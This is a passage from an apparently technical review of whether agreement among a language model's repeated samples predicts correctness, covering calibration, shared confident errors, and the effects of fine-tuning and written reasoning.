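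Stated confidence had the lowest average error rate along its risk-coverage curve, 0.30 against 0.44 for agreement and 0.41 for P(True). But Ding could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions, and these may have been easier. Averaging the three rankings gave the best calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.13 against 0.30 for agreement. Some of that good calibration may be coincidence, because average ranks centre on the middle of the scale and mini was right about half the time.

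*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, using three reasoning models and 17 tasks. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Subjects | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Agreement, 2 answers | Agreement, 5 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Both combined, 2 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
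| Other science and technical subjects | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Outside mathematics, one answer with a stated confidence predicted correctness about as well as agreement among five answers. Agreement still added information, and averaging the two signals over only two answers worked better than agreement among eight. Two answers either match or differ, so agreement alone gives most right and wrong answers the same score, and stated confidence can separate them. Del and colleagues calculated each AUROC within one task before averaging, so the average doesn't measure whether agreement can show that law questions are harder than engineering questions. With eight samples, the AUROC for agreement was 0.67 in law and 0.84 in engineering.

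The length of a single answer is another signal that takes little compute to obtain. Models tend to write more on problems they get wrong. On MATH-500, Althoubi found an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.87 for length among the Qwen3 models, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for agreement among eight samples. Length was much less informative on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi also used MATH-500 to fit a score that combined agreement with five other signals, including length and token probabilities but not stated confidence. On the other four benchmarks, this score was no better than agreement alone.

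A smaller test also suggests that agreement adds information about whether an answer is correct. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) used 300 school mathematics problems and found that, after controlling for the length of the question and the reasoning, the odds of a correct answer were 1.7 times as high for each standard deviation increase in agreement among three samples. However, the best signal seems to vary. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods on four models, including GPT-5-mini, and found that no method was best in every setting. Methods that combined several signals did well in most settings.

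### Disagreement or ordinary difficulty?

Samples may disagree because a question is hard for everyone. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested this with financial forecasts, where a naive forecast can serve as a baseline. A commercial platform had prompted Google's Gemini models to predict price changes about three months ahead from seven investment perspectives, such as "contrarian forensic" and "paradigm shift". Ramdowar measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the seven forecasts. The data covered 232 assets, mostly shares, and four rounds of forecasts issued between April and July 2026, giving 928 outcomes.

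| Disagreement | Average error of the council | Average error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 points | 9.9 points |
| Second quarter | 13.1 points | 13.1 points |
| Third quarter | 16.1 points | 15.8 points |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 points | 21.2 points |

The council's error doubled from the quarter with the least disagreement to the quarter with the most, but the error of a forecast that involved no AI rose by the same amount. The council disagreed more about volatile assets, which anyone could have identified from past prices. The quarter of assets with the least volatile recent prices had an average error of 8.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the quarter with the least disagreement, but this advantage disappeared without the first round of forecasts. After Ramdowar adjusted for volatility, recent price trends and the size of the forecast, disagreement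 had no detectable link with error.

Agreement on direction was also misleading. When at least six of the seven forecasts predicted the same direction, the direction of their average was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. When Ramdowar scored the most common direction instead, the figures were 53% and 54%. The apparent value of agreement came from scoring the average, because a few large forecasts can pull the average away from the majority when the forecasts are divided.

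Overall, the council did no better than predicting no change, with an average error of 15.2 points against 15.0. Half its forecasts were within about three points of zero, so their errors could differ from the baseline's by at most about that much. With so little skill overall, the council is a poor test of whether agreement identifies its most skilful forecasts. Ramdowar, who founded the company behind the platform, also warns that four overlapping periods are weak evidence about other market conditions.

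The result doesn't carry over directly to factual questions, but the same test can be used on them. A researcher could check whether disagreement among one model's samples predicts another model's errors as well as it predicts the first model's own. If it does, the disagreement mostly measures how hard the question is. It would still help a user decide which answers to check, but it would reveal little about the particular model's reliability.

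### What agreement can be used for

Agreement is most reliable for ranking answers, for example to decide which ones a person should check first. In most of these tests its AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95, and the ranking often carries over to other models. When Althoubi fitted the six-signal score to one model family and applied it to another, five of the six AUROCs were above 0.80. Choosing among different answers to the same question is harder. Althoubi ran 280 tests of weighting the votes by confidence signals, and none showed a significant improvement over a plain majority vote.

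Agreement can also show when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the collected answers, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus had formed. This used 60% fewer samples than drawing all 50 and gave the same error rate. The method works even when agreement is a poor guide to correctness, because it only has to predict the majority answer.

More samples do not help when a model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a majority vote over many samples will nearly always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of GPQA questions for a small Qwen model and on 66% for a small Llama model. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions.

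Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model helps only if that model is better at them. Ding simulated this on GPQA with the three GPT-4.1 models. Routing by agreement achieved at most 36% accuracy, compared with 34% for random routing and 40% for always using GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 alone scored 33%, so routing the difficult questions to it wasted money.

Even if agreement ranks answers well, withholding those with low agreement works only if the remaining answers are accurate enough for their purpose. For a user who can accept errors in 10% of answers, an agreement threshold of 0.8 is too low for every GPT-4.1 model on GPQA, because more than 10% of the remaining answers are wrong. The threshold has to be chosen using graded answers to similar questions, and for some models no threshold may be strict enough.

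Agreement is least safe to use as a probability that an answer is correct. On GPQA, the expected calibration error of Ding's models ranged from 0.22 to 0.41, and Lamb and colleagues found that the usual fixed temperatures also gave poorly calibrated confidence on short factual questions. A correction learned on one model may not work for another. Althoubi's six-signal score ranked Olmo-3's answers almost as well when fitted to Gemma-3 as when fitted to Olmo-3 itself (AUROC 0.84 against 0.87), but its expected calibration error was much higher (0.34 against 0.10).

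## Why do samples agree on wrong answers?

In Ding's audit, when GPT-4.1's samples largely agreed on an answer to a GPQA question, that answer was wrong nearly half the time. Repeated sampling failed to expose these errors because it varies only the random choice of tokens. Every sample comes from the same weights, so anything the model learned wrongly can affect all of them.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Asked for the lightest of the widely used structural metals, a model answered "aluminum" every time, although magnesium is lighter. Asked which moon shows when the Earth is between the moon and the sun, a model always answered "a new moon" instead of "a full moon". Tan and colleagues found the claim about aluminum on blogs and in informal articles, which may have been in the training data. They attributed the second error to confusion between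 two closely related ideas. Without access to the training data, they could not confirm either explanation.

### A shared fault leaves no trace in the spread

Suppose a model answers the question about metals with "aluminum" 95% of the time and "magnesium" 5% of the time. Ten samples then have a 60% chance of all being "aluminum". A thousand samples would measure the 95% precisely, but the majority answer would still be wrong. Likewise, adding members to China's GRAPES ensemble would not have removed its warm bias.

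The GRAPES bias was easier to correct than a language model's mistakes, because it persisted at each location and forecasters could estimate it from past errors. A user can't predict from a model's mistake about metals which way it will err on a question about the moon. Over a whole test, such mistakes may average out to no overall bias. In that case they violate Dirkson and Buehner's covariance condition, because the samples resemble one another more than they resemble the truth.

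Samples can be independent on each question and still be strongly correlated over a test. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Two samples are both right on 45% of questions, compared with 36% if every question were equally hard. This gives a correlation of 0.375 between the correctness of one sample and that of another. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

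N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. At 0.375, ten samples are worth about 2.3 independent votes, and no number of samples is worth more than 2.7. The formula is only a rough guide to voting, because it ignores how the wrong votes divide, but it does show why extra samples soon stop helping.

Samples can share a weakness in reading as well as a false belief. Models often use information from some parts of a long document better than information from others. Byerly (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, found that majority voting amplified the resulting errors. All the samples read the same document in the same order, so if one overlooks a passage, the others are likely to overlook it too.

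### How much a fixed preference explains

If each question simply has its own favourite wrong answer, independent samples should agree on it about as often as they do in practice. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this on the answers that Ding's course members had collected. A run here is one set of 50 samples for one question. They looked only at runs with a wrong majority answer and defined an index of agreement:

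Γ = (average agreement in wrong runs) / d, where d = (1 − p) / (C − 1)

Here p is the accuracy of single samples and C is the number of possible answers. The scale d is the share each wrong option would get if errors were spread evenly. If single samples are right 40% of the time on questions with four options, d is 0.6/3, or 0.2, and an average agreement of 0.8 in wrong runs gives an index of 4. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, Zhang and colleagues report an index of 4.94 with an accuracy of 47%, which implies an average agreement of 0.87 when the majority was wrong.

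They then calculated the index that a fixed preference would produce. They set aside one wrong run and used the question's other runs to estimate how often the model was right and how often it gave each wrong answer. From these probabilities they simulated runs of independent votes, kept those with a wrong majority, and computed their index. The simulated index divided by the real one is the share of wrong agreement that a fixed preference explains. The scale d cancels out of this ratio.

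For example, suppose a question has three runs and the right answer is A. In the run set aside, 90% of the samples answer B. If the other two runs also give 90% B and 10% A, the simulated runs have an average agreement of 0.9. With d at 0.2, the index is 4.5 for both the run set aside and the simulated runs, so the fixed preference explains everything. If one of the other runs gives 90% C instead, the pooled estimate is 10% A, 45% B and 45% C. Simulated runs of 50 votes then have an average agreement of about 0.5, so their index is 2.5 and the share explained drops to 0.56. It drops because the most common answer now differs between runs, although the samples within each run agree just as much as before.

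For the GPT-4.1 family, the results were as follows. Dividing the number of runs by the number of questions gives the second column.

| Model | Runs per question | Share explained, GPQA | Share explained, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| mini | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| mini, reasoning in writing | 2.4 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

A simpler simulation, in which wrong votes fell evenly on all the wrong options, explained only 34–55% of the agreement on wrong answers. Most of that agreement therefore comes from the model's tendency to give particular wrong answers to particular questions.

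Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, using one prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and four runs of 32 samples per question. The share explained was between 1.00 and 1.06 for every model on both tests. Values above 1 arise because three runs give only a rough estimate of the preference, which makes the simulated votes too concentrated. When the researchers generated artificial data from fixed preferences and analysed it the same way, they got almost exactly the same overshoot.

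Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between GPT-4.1 and the open-weight models changes both the model family and the sampling procedure. The GPT-4.1 runs came from 53 people using their own prompts, while the open-weight runs all came from one fixed procedure. We therefore can't tell from these data whether GPT-4.1's samples share a fault that the open-weight models lack or whether the difference comes from the sampling procedure.

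The procedure is the more likely cause. Separate requests with the same prompt and settings are independent draws from one distribution, so any model should produce a share close to 1 under a fixed procedure. The open-weight result mainly confirms that the calculation works. When the prompts come from many people, the most likely answer can change from run to run, as in the example with B and C. Mini without written reasoning had by far the most runs per question and the lowest shares on both tests. When Zhang and colleagues let the model's preference vary between simulated runs, the simulated answers on AIME agreed even more than the real ones.

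They also paired mini's runs on the same question from different batches of Ding's data. On GPQA, the majority answer differed in 40% of pairs. Even when the first run had agreement of at least 0.98, the second run had a different majority answer 17% of the time. A nearly unanimous answer may therefore depend on the wording of the prompt, which repeated sampling does not vary.

On AIME, the majority answer differed in 82% of pairs, and in 78% when the first run had agreement of at least 0.84. These figures are suspiciously high. In the 20% of mini's AIME runs with the most agreement, the majority answer was right 74% of the time, and a model that is usually right on such questions should usually reach the same answer again. Differences between batches, or mistakes in matching their questions, may have contributed. Either problem would also lower the share explained on AIME, so the AIME part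 of the decomposition is less reliable than the GPQA part.

### A growing share of errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues measured how common unanimous errors are in models of different sizes. They called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same thing as that answer. The table shows their counts for TriviaQA.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share |
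|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
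| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The largest models made far fewer errors, but nearly all the improvement was in errors on which the samples disagreed. The number of self-consistent errors rose with model size at first and then roughly levelled off. A very small model often has no firm answer to a trivia question, so its samples scatter. A larger model is more likely to have a firm answer, which is sometimes wrong. Disagreement may therefore reveal a smaller share of errors as models improve. The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the sampling, since a higher temperature would make some of the unanimous samples disagree. The number fell steeply as Tan and colleagues drew more samples, then levelled off after about ten.

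Tan and colleagues tested error detection on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed correct answers with self-consistent errors in one set and with other errors in another, then measured how well several methods separated correct answers from errors in each set.

| Method | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
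| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail here, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for the lack of disagreement among their samples. Right answers sometimes come with a little disagreement, so the errors can look more certain than the right answers. The probe, a small network trained on examples of right and wrong answers to recognise errors from the model's internal activations, still separated many self-consistent errors from right answers. The model's computation therefore contains information about correctness that is missing from its sampled answers. Adding a probe of a second model's activations raised the range to 0.81–0.93, which fits the finding that most of these errors are specific to one model.

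Other ways of measuring disagreement don't solve the problem. Using the GPT-4.1 data, Zhang and colleagues compared agreement with the chance that two samples match (one minus pairwise disagreement). Over all the runs, the AUROC was 0.770 for agreement and 0.769 for the chance of a match.

### Confident errors despite the right knowledge

A model can be confidently wrong even on a question it is able to answer correctly. In *HACK* ("hallucinations along certainty and knowledge axes"), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated errors due to missing knowledge from errors on questions the model could answer. They counted an answer as known if a model gave it in all six attempts, one greedy and five at a temperature of 0.5, with three example questions in the prompt. They then changed the prompt and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

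Harmless changes caused errors on 4–14% of the known questions. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but the Arctic fox when it was asked for truthful and accurate responses. After a similar instruction, Mistral-7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

Between 9% and 43% of these errors were highly certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Simhi and colleagues used three measures: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from errors. "Highly certain" therefore means as certain as a typical right answer, and the samples need not have been unanimous. By semantic entropy, 11% of Mistral's errors on TriviaQA and 20%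 on Natural Questions were highly certain. For the version trained to follow instructions, the shares were 23% and 31%.

Errors made with high certainty were also more likely than other errors to recur when the prompt changed. Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of high-certainty errors on Natural Questions under pairs of prompts, dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in either. When they measured certainty with semantic entropy, the average overlap was 13–27%, compared with 4–10% for randomly chosen errors. High-certainty errors are therefore partly a stable feature of the model, although most did not recur under another prompt.

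To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted the models' internal activations away from patterns typical of errors and towards patterns typical of right answers. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on TriviaQA questions classified as known, but only 5–7% of the errors on questions classified as unknown. The difference supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

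Simhi and colleagues deliberately caused these errors by changing the prompts, in models with only 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary use of current systems. But the study shows that samples can share an error because of how the prompt steers the model to an answer. Repeating that prompt reproduces the error, even when the same model would answer correctly under another prompt.

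### Most errors can be consistent even when agreement is informative

Newer models make confident errors too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of 200 finance questions. Despite the title, the models answered the questions themselves rather than grading other systems' work. The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, rewording the question or translating it, and made three variants of each kind. For each kind, they scored the consistency of the original answer and the three variant answers from 0 to 1, counting 0.8 or above as high.

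| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistency was a useful signal, since inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong. But 60% of the errors were in the high-consistency group, because that group contained nearly 90% of the answers. Rejecting every inconsistent answer would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% among the remaining answers. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

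The researchers regard the result as robust because it barely changes when they raise the threshold from 0.6 to 1. Most of this stability comes from how the score is calculated. For multiple-choice questions, the score is one minus the ratio of the four answers' entropy to its maximum. Four matching answers score 1 and a three-to-one split scores 0.59. No score falls between these, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects the same multiple-choice results. The 23,170 results also come from only 800 questions, each tested many times, so a mistake repeated on one question can count as dozens of consistent errors.

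### When wrong answers scatter

Agreement should predict correctness better when a question has many possible wrong answers. If a model guesses at random among four options, at least five of ten samples will give the same answer on 31% of questions. Random guesses on AIME would almost never agree that often. Wrong answers caused by mistakes at different points in a calculation should also vary widely, while correct calculations all lead to the same number.

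Nitarach claims to have measured how wrong answers scatter in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Nitarach estimated the correlation between attempts from the number of correct attempts on each problem. All 19 estimates were negative, and those from seven or more attempts averaged −0.12. Nitarach concluded that wrong answers scatter across many values and that varying the prompt could not make the attempts more independent.

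The estimates do not support that conclusion, because the formula gives the same result whatever the votes. With v right attempts out of N and an estimated accuracy of v/N, it reduces to

ρ = −1 / (N − 1)

The value is −0.5 for three attempts, −0.14 for eight and −0.07 for 16, which matches what Nitarach reports. The formula compares the attempts on each problem with that problem's success rate, which removes the differences between problems that create the correlation.

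Other figures in the same paper suggest that the correlation over the whole competition was high. Single attempts by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, were right 69% of the time. If every problem had that success rate, 20 attempts would almost never all fail. Yet the competition's hosts found that all 20 attempts failed on four or five of the 50 problems. Nitarach also reports that the right answer sometimes appeared among the eight attempts but lost the vote to a more common wrong one, which could not happen if the wrong answers all differed.

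The GPT-4.1 data provide better evidence that errors scatter when answers are open-ended. In the runs Zhang and colleagues used to estimate each question's preference, each model gave an average of between 20 and 69 different wrong answers per question on AIME, and only about two on GPQA. Agreement also separated right from wrong majority answers better on AIME than on GPQA.

| Model | AUROC, GPQA (four options) | AUROC, AIME (open answers) |
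|---|---|---|
| nano | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| mini | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Lucky guesses, which almost never happen on AIME, account for some of this difference. The two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the figures don't isolate the effect of having more possible answers. High agreement didn't guarantee a correct answer on AIME either. In the 20% of GPT-4.1's runs with the most agreement, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time, though this was more than three times the accuracy of the model's single samples.

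Whether samples agree on a wrong answer depends less on how many answers are possible than on whether the model's attempts go wrong in the same way. The answers in FinQA, one of the four finance sets, are numbers that the model must calculate from tables in company reports. FinQA had the highest share of consistent errors, with 271 of its 327 errors (83%) in the high-consistency group, compared with 48–60% for the multiple-choice sets. A model that takes a figure from the wrong row of a table, or misunderstands which ratio to calculate, can do the rest of the calculation correctly and get the same wrong number every time. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

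## Which kinds of training and prompting leave sampled answers calibrated?

Developers first produce a base model by training it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then usually train it further to follow instructions, give answers people prefer, or solve problems whose answers a program can check. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model asked for a direct answer is usually well calibrated, but further training and written reasoning often spoil its calibration. Ding suggests that this further training may explain GPT-4.1's high agreement on GPQA.

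### How predicting text can produce calibrated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues set out to explain why base models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers, even though nobody trains them to be. They treat the model as a classifier in which each class is a group of answers with the same meaning, and the model's confidence is the total probability of the largest group.

Suppose that on some set of questions the largest group always has a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. A simple adjustment that multiplies the probability of every text in that group by 0.64, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one, would improve the model's predictions. It would lower the largest group's probability from 0.7 to 0.6 and raise the other answers' total from 0.3 to 0.4.

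Base models learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that occurred. The adjustment raises the loss by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where the largest group is right, and lowers it by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288, on the other 40%. The average change is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023, so the adjusted model has a lower loss.

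The same calculation works for any confidence c and accuracy a. If the adjustment multiplies the largest group by eᵗ before rescaling, then

change in loss = ln(1 − c + c eᵗ) − a t

This curve is convex and its slope at t = 0 is c − a, so t = 0 is its lowest point exactly when c equals a. An adjustment of this kind can therefore lower a model's loss if and only if the model is miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment from a given family lowers its loss. They prove that, for the family described here, local loss optimality is equivalent to calibration of the top answer.

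Training may not find a better model even if one exists. A language model can make the adjustment only through its next-token probabilities. To make "Canberra" less likely as a final answer, it must lower the probability of openings that usually lead to "Canberra", which requires an estimate of where each opening leads. The theory therefore predicts calibration only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, though it does not need to identify the correct answer.

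The three steps of the argument have different levels of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Calibration of the top answer is equivalent to local loss optimality | Proved |
| Training on text leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker result in earlier work |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Conjectured, with a proof that a small circuit could compute the adjustment from running estimates of the final answer |

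The theory applies to questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions on which semantic entropy did badly. The theory also covers only the most common answer, because a model would have to learn too many different adjustments to calibrate the probability of every possible answer. Kirsch and Gal pointed out that the equality between disagreement and error also depends on the less common answers, so it may not hold even for a model that fits the theory perfectly.

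### The test on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four datasets contained mathematics problems, one at school level (GSM8K) and one mostly at competition level (OpenMathInstruct-2). The other two contained factual questions. These were TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the second of which was chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Using prompts with five worked examples, they asked the models for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, on the mathematics datasets, written reasoning followed by an answer.

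| | Word, phrase or sentence | Written reasoning (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned models | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

For base models giving direct answers, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model can get most trivia questions wrong and still have samples whose level of agreement matches how often their answers are correct.

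A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B helps separate the effects of two kinds of further training. One version was the base model. Another had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers with the same cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. The
third had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. Three related models are a small sample, but the result fits the theory, which covers only training with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as cross-entropy.

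Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a more obvious case. The reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose answer A is right for 60% of a set of questions and answer B for the other 40%, and the model cannot tell which questions are which. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it is calibrated and its average reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always answers A, its average reward is 0.60. The reward therefore favours samples that all agree on A, even though A is wrong for 40% of the questions.

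In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence during this kind of training. On AIME problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of that confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They measured confidence in single answers, not agreement among samples. If agreement behaves the same way, it will be too high and too uniform to rank answers well.

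Without a term that rewards variety, a model that spreads its probability over several correct texts earns the same reward as one that puts it all on a single correct text. Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that every optimal model does the latter, but their proof shows only that some optimal models do. The concentration on a single answer that they and others observe must therefore depend partly on how training proceeds and on questions the model cannot solve reliably.

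### Why written reasoning can make a model underconfident

Language models are usually overconfident, but base models became underconfident when they reasoned, because a majority vote can be much more accurate than a single sample. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 40% of its attempts at a school mathematics problem, and the mistakes lead to many different wrong numbers. The right answer gets only 60% of the samples but still wins the vote. Across many such problems, agreement averages 0.6, while the majority answer is right nearly 100% of the time. Forecasters would call such an ensemble overdispersive.

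Training on text would lower the loss by shifting probability towards the most common answer, but the model usually can't tell what that answer will be until it has done the reasoning that improves its accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a small trainable component to base models and training it to give final answers directly, in the same proportions as the original model's samples. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 with three answer styles on GSM8K. The models were well calibrated where the component predicted their answers well. Its predictions were poor, and calibration was worse, for all the runs with written reasoning and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers. In principle, a developer could use this method to predict calibration without knowing the correct answers. But the evidence is only 15 results from one model family and one dataset, and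 most of the relationship comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers.

### Confident errors after further training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted the confident wrong answers that five base models and their instruction-tuned versions gave to 22,267 factual questions. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers, and the tuned versions between 560 and 2,061. Part of the increase came from the chat format normally used with tuned models. In a separate comparison without that format, three tuned models still gave 4 to 14 times as many confident wrong answers as their base versions.

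These counts exaggerate the loss of calibration, because tuned models also gave many more confident right answers. Huang and colleagues followed Llama-3.1-8B through three stages of further training with published recipes. The last column shows the share of confident answers that were right at each stage.

| Stage | Questions answered confidently | Right among those |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7% | 96% |
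| After supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 92% |
| After DPO | 24% | 88% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 28% | 87% |

Confident answers became less accurate at every stage, including the supervised one. But most of these answers were about three tokens long, and a three-token answer can pass the 0.95 threshold with an overall probability as low as 0.86 (0.95³). The last row is therefore not clear evidence of overconfidence. The tuned version of Mistral-7B is a better example, since only 75% of its 5,537 confident answers were right.

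The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study's tables conflict. In the main table, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after tuning, but in the breakdown by dataset it rises on both sets of questions. Confident errors increase greatly in both tables.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether agreement among samples could detect these errors. From each of two tuned models, they took 500 confident errors and 500 confident correct answers and drew ten samples per question. Agreement separated the errors from the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, barely better than guessing. They conclude that repeated sampling fails because the tuned models keep producing the same false answer.

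Restricting a test to confident answers lowers any such score, however, because it removes the uncertain answers, which are the easiest to flag. For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exact probabilities have an AUROC of 0.83 over all questions but only 0.67 over those with confidence of at least 0.95. Ten samples are too few to measure the small differences in confidence that remain. In this range, all ten match on 79% of the questions the model gets right and 72% of those it gets wrong, so the AUROC of agreement is only about 0.53.

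The reported agreement scores are therefore close to what a perfectly calibrated model would produce under the same restriction. On the same questions, the average token probability had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B, so some information about correctness remained after the restriction but was lost in sampling. The 75% accuracy of answers that looked nearly certain is stronger evidence that tuning damaged calibration.

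The figures reported for agreement are also inconsistent. The same table lists false-alarm rates of 8% and 0% for agreement when it catches 95% of errors. Those rates would require an AUROC of at least 0.87, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

### Reasoning models in 2026

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reach a more favourable conclusion about models that reason at length. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from 12 tuned models, usually with ten samples per prompt. Five of the models were reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b and the Thinking version of Qwen3. They report that agreement among samples was well calibrated across models and subjects, even on GPQA, while stated confidence and P(True) were not.

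This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that tuning and reasoning break calibration, because the two studies measured different things. Nakkiran and colleagues scored the majority answer, while Müller and colleagues scored every sample, including those in the minority, by the share of samples that agreed with it. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues also asked about each option separately, so each sample accepted or rejected one option.

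With only two possible judgments, the minority is wrong whenever the majority is right, so the lower half of the reliability diagram mirrors the upper half. Suppose majority judgments were right 70% of the time at every level of agreement, so that agreement did not help predict which majorities were right. Minority judgments would be right 30% of the time, and agreement and accuracy would still have a correlation of about 0.90 across the bins. Müller and colleagues use this correlation as one of their main measures for comparing methods.

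Accuracy also rose strongly with agreement on arithmetic questions, which lack this exact symmetry. The study is therefore evidence that agreement is the best of the four signals it tested on reasoning models, but much weaker evidence that a majority answer with 80% agreement will be right 80% of the time.

Its separate test of token probabilities found large differences between reasoning models. gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one option, as many instruction-tuned models do. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose written reasoning compared several options, spread their probability more widely and were often calibrated at least as well as base models. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not disclosed enough about the training for anyone to test it.

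Reasoning may even improve the calibration of a model that starts out overconfident. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning lowered the calibration error of agreement in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that could be compared. For Gemma3-4B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the error dropped from 0.52 to 0.27. In most of the 16 combinations, however, reasoning made the calibration of token probabilities worse.

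These results may be consistent with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. If further training makes samples too similar and reasoning adds variation between them, the two effects may partly cancel. This would also explain why Ding found that mini's agreement on GPQA was slightly lower and more informative when it reasoned in writing. But the effects may not cancel on every test, as the tuned models' opposite results on GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 suggest.

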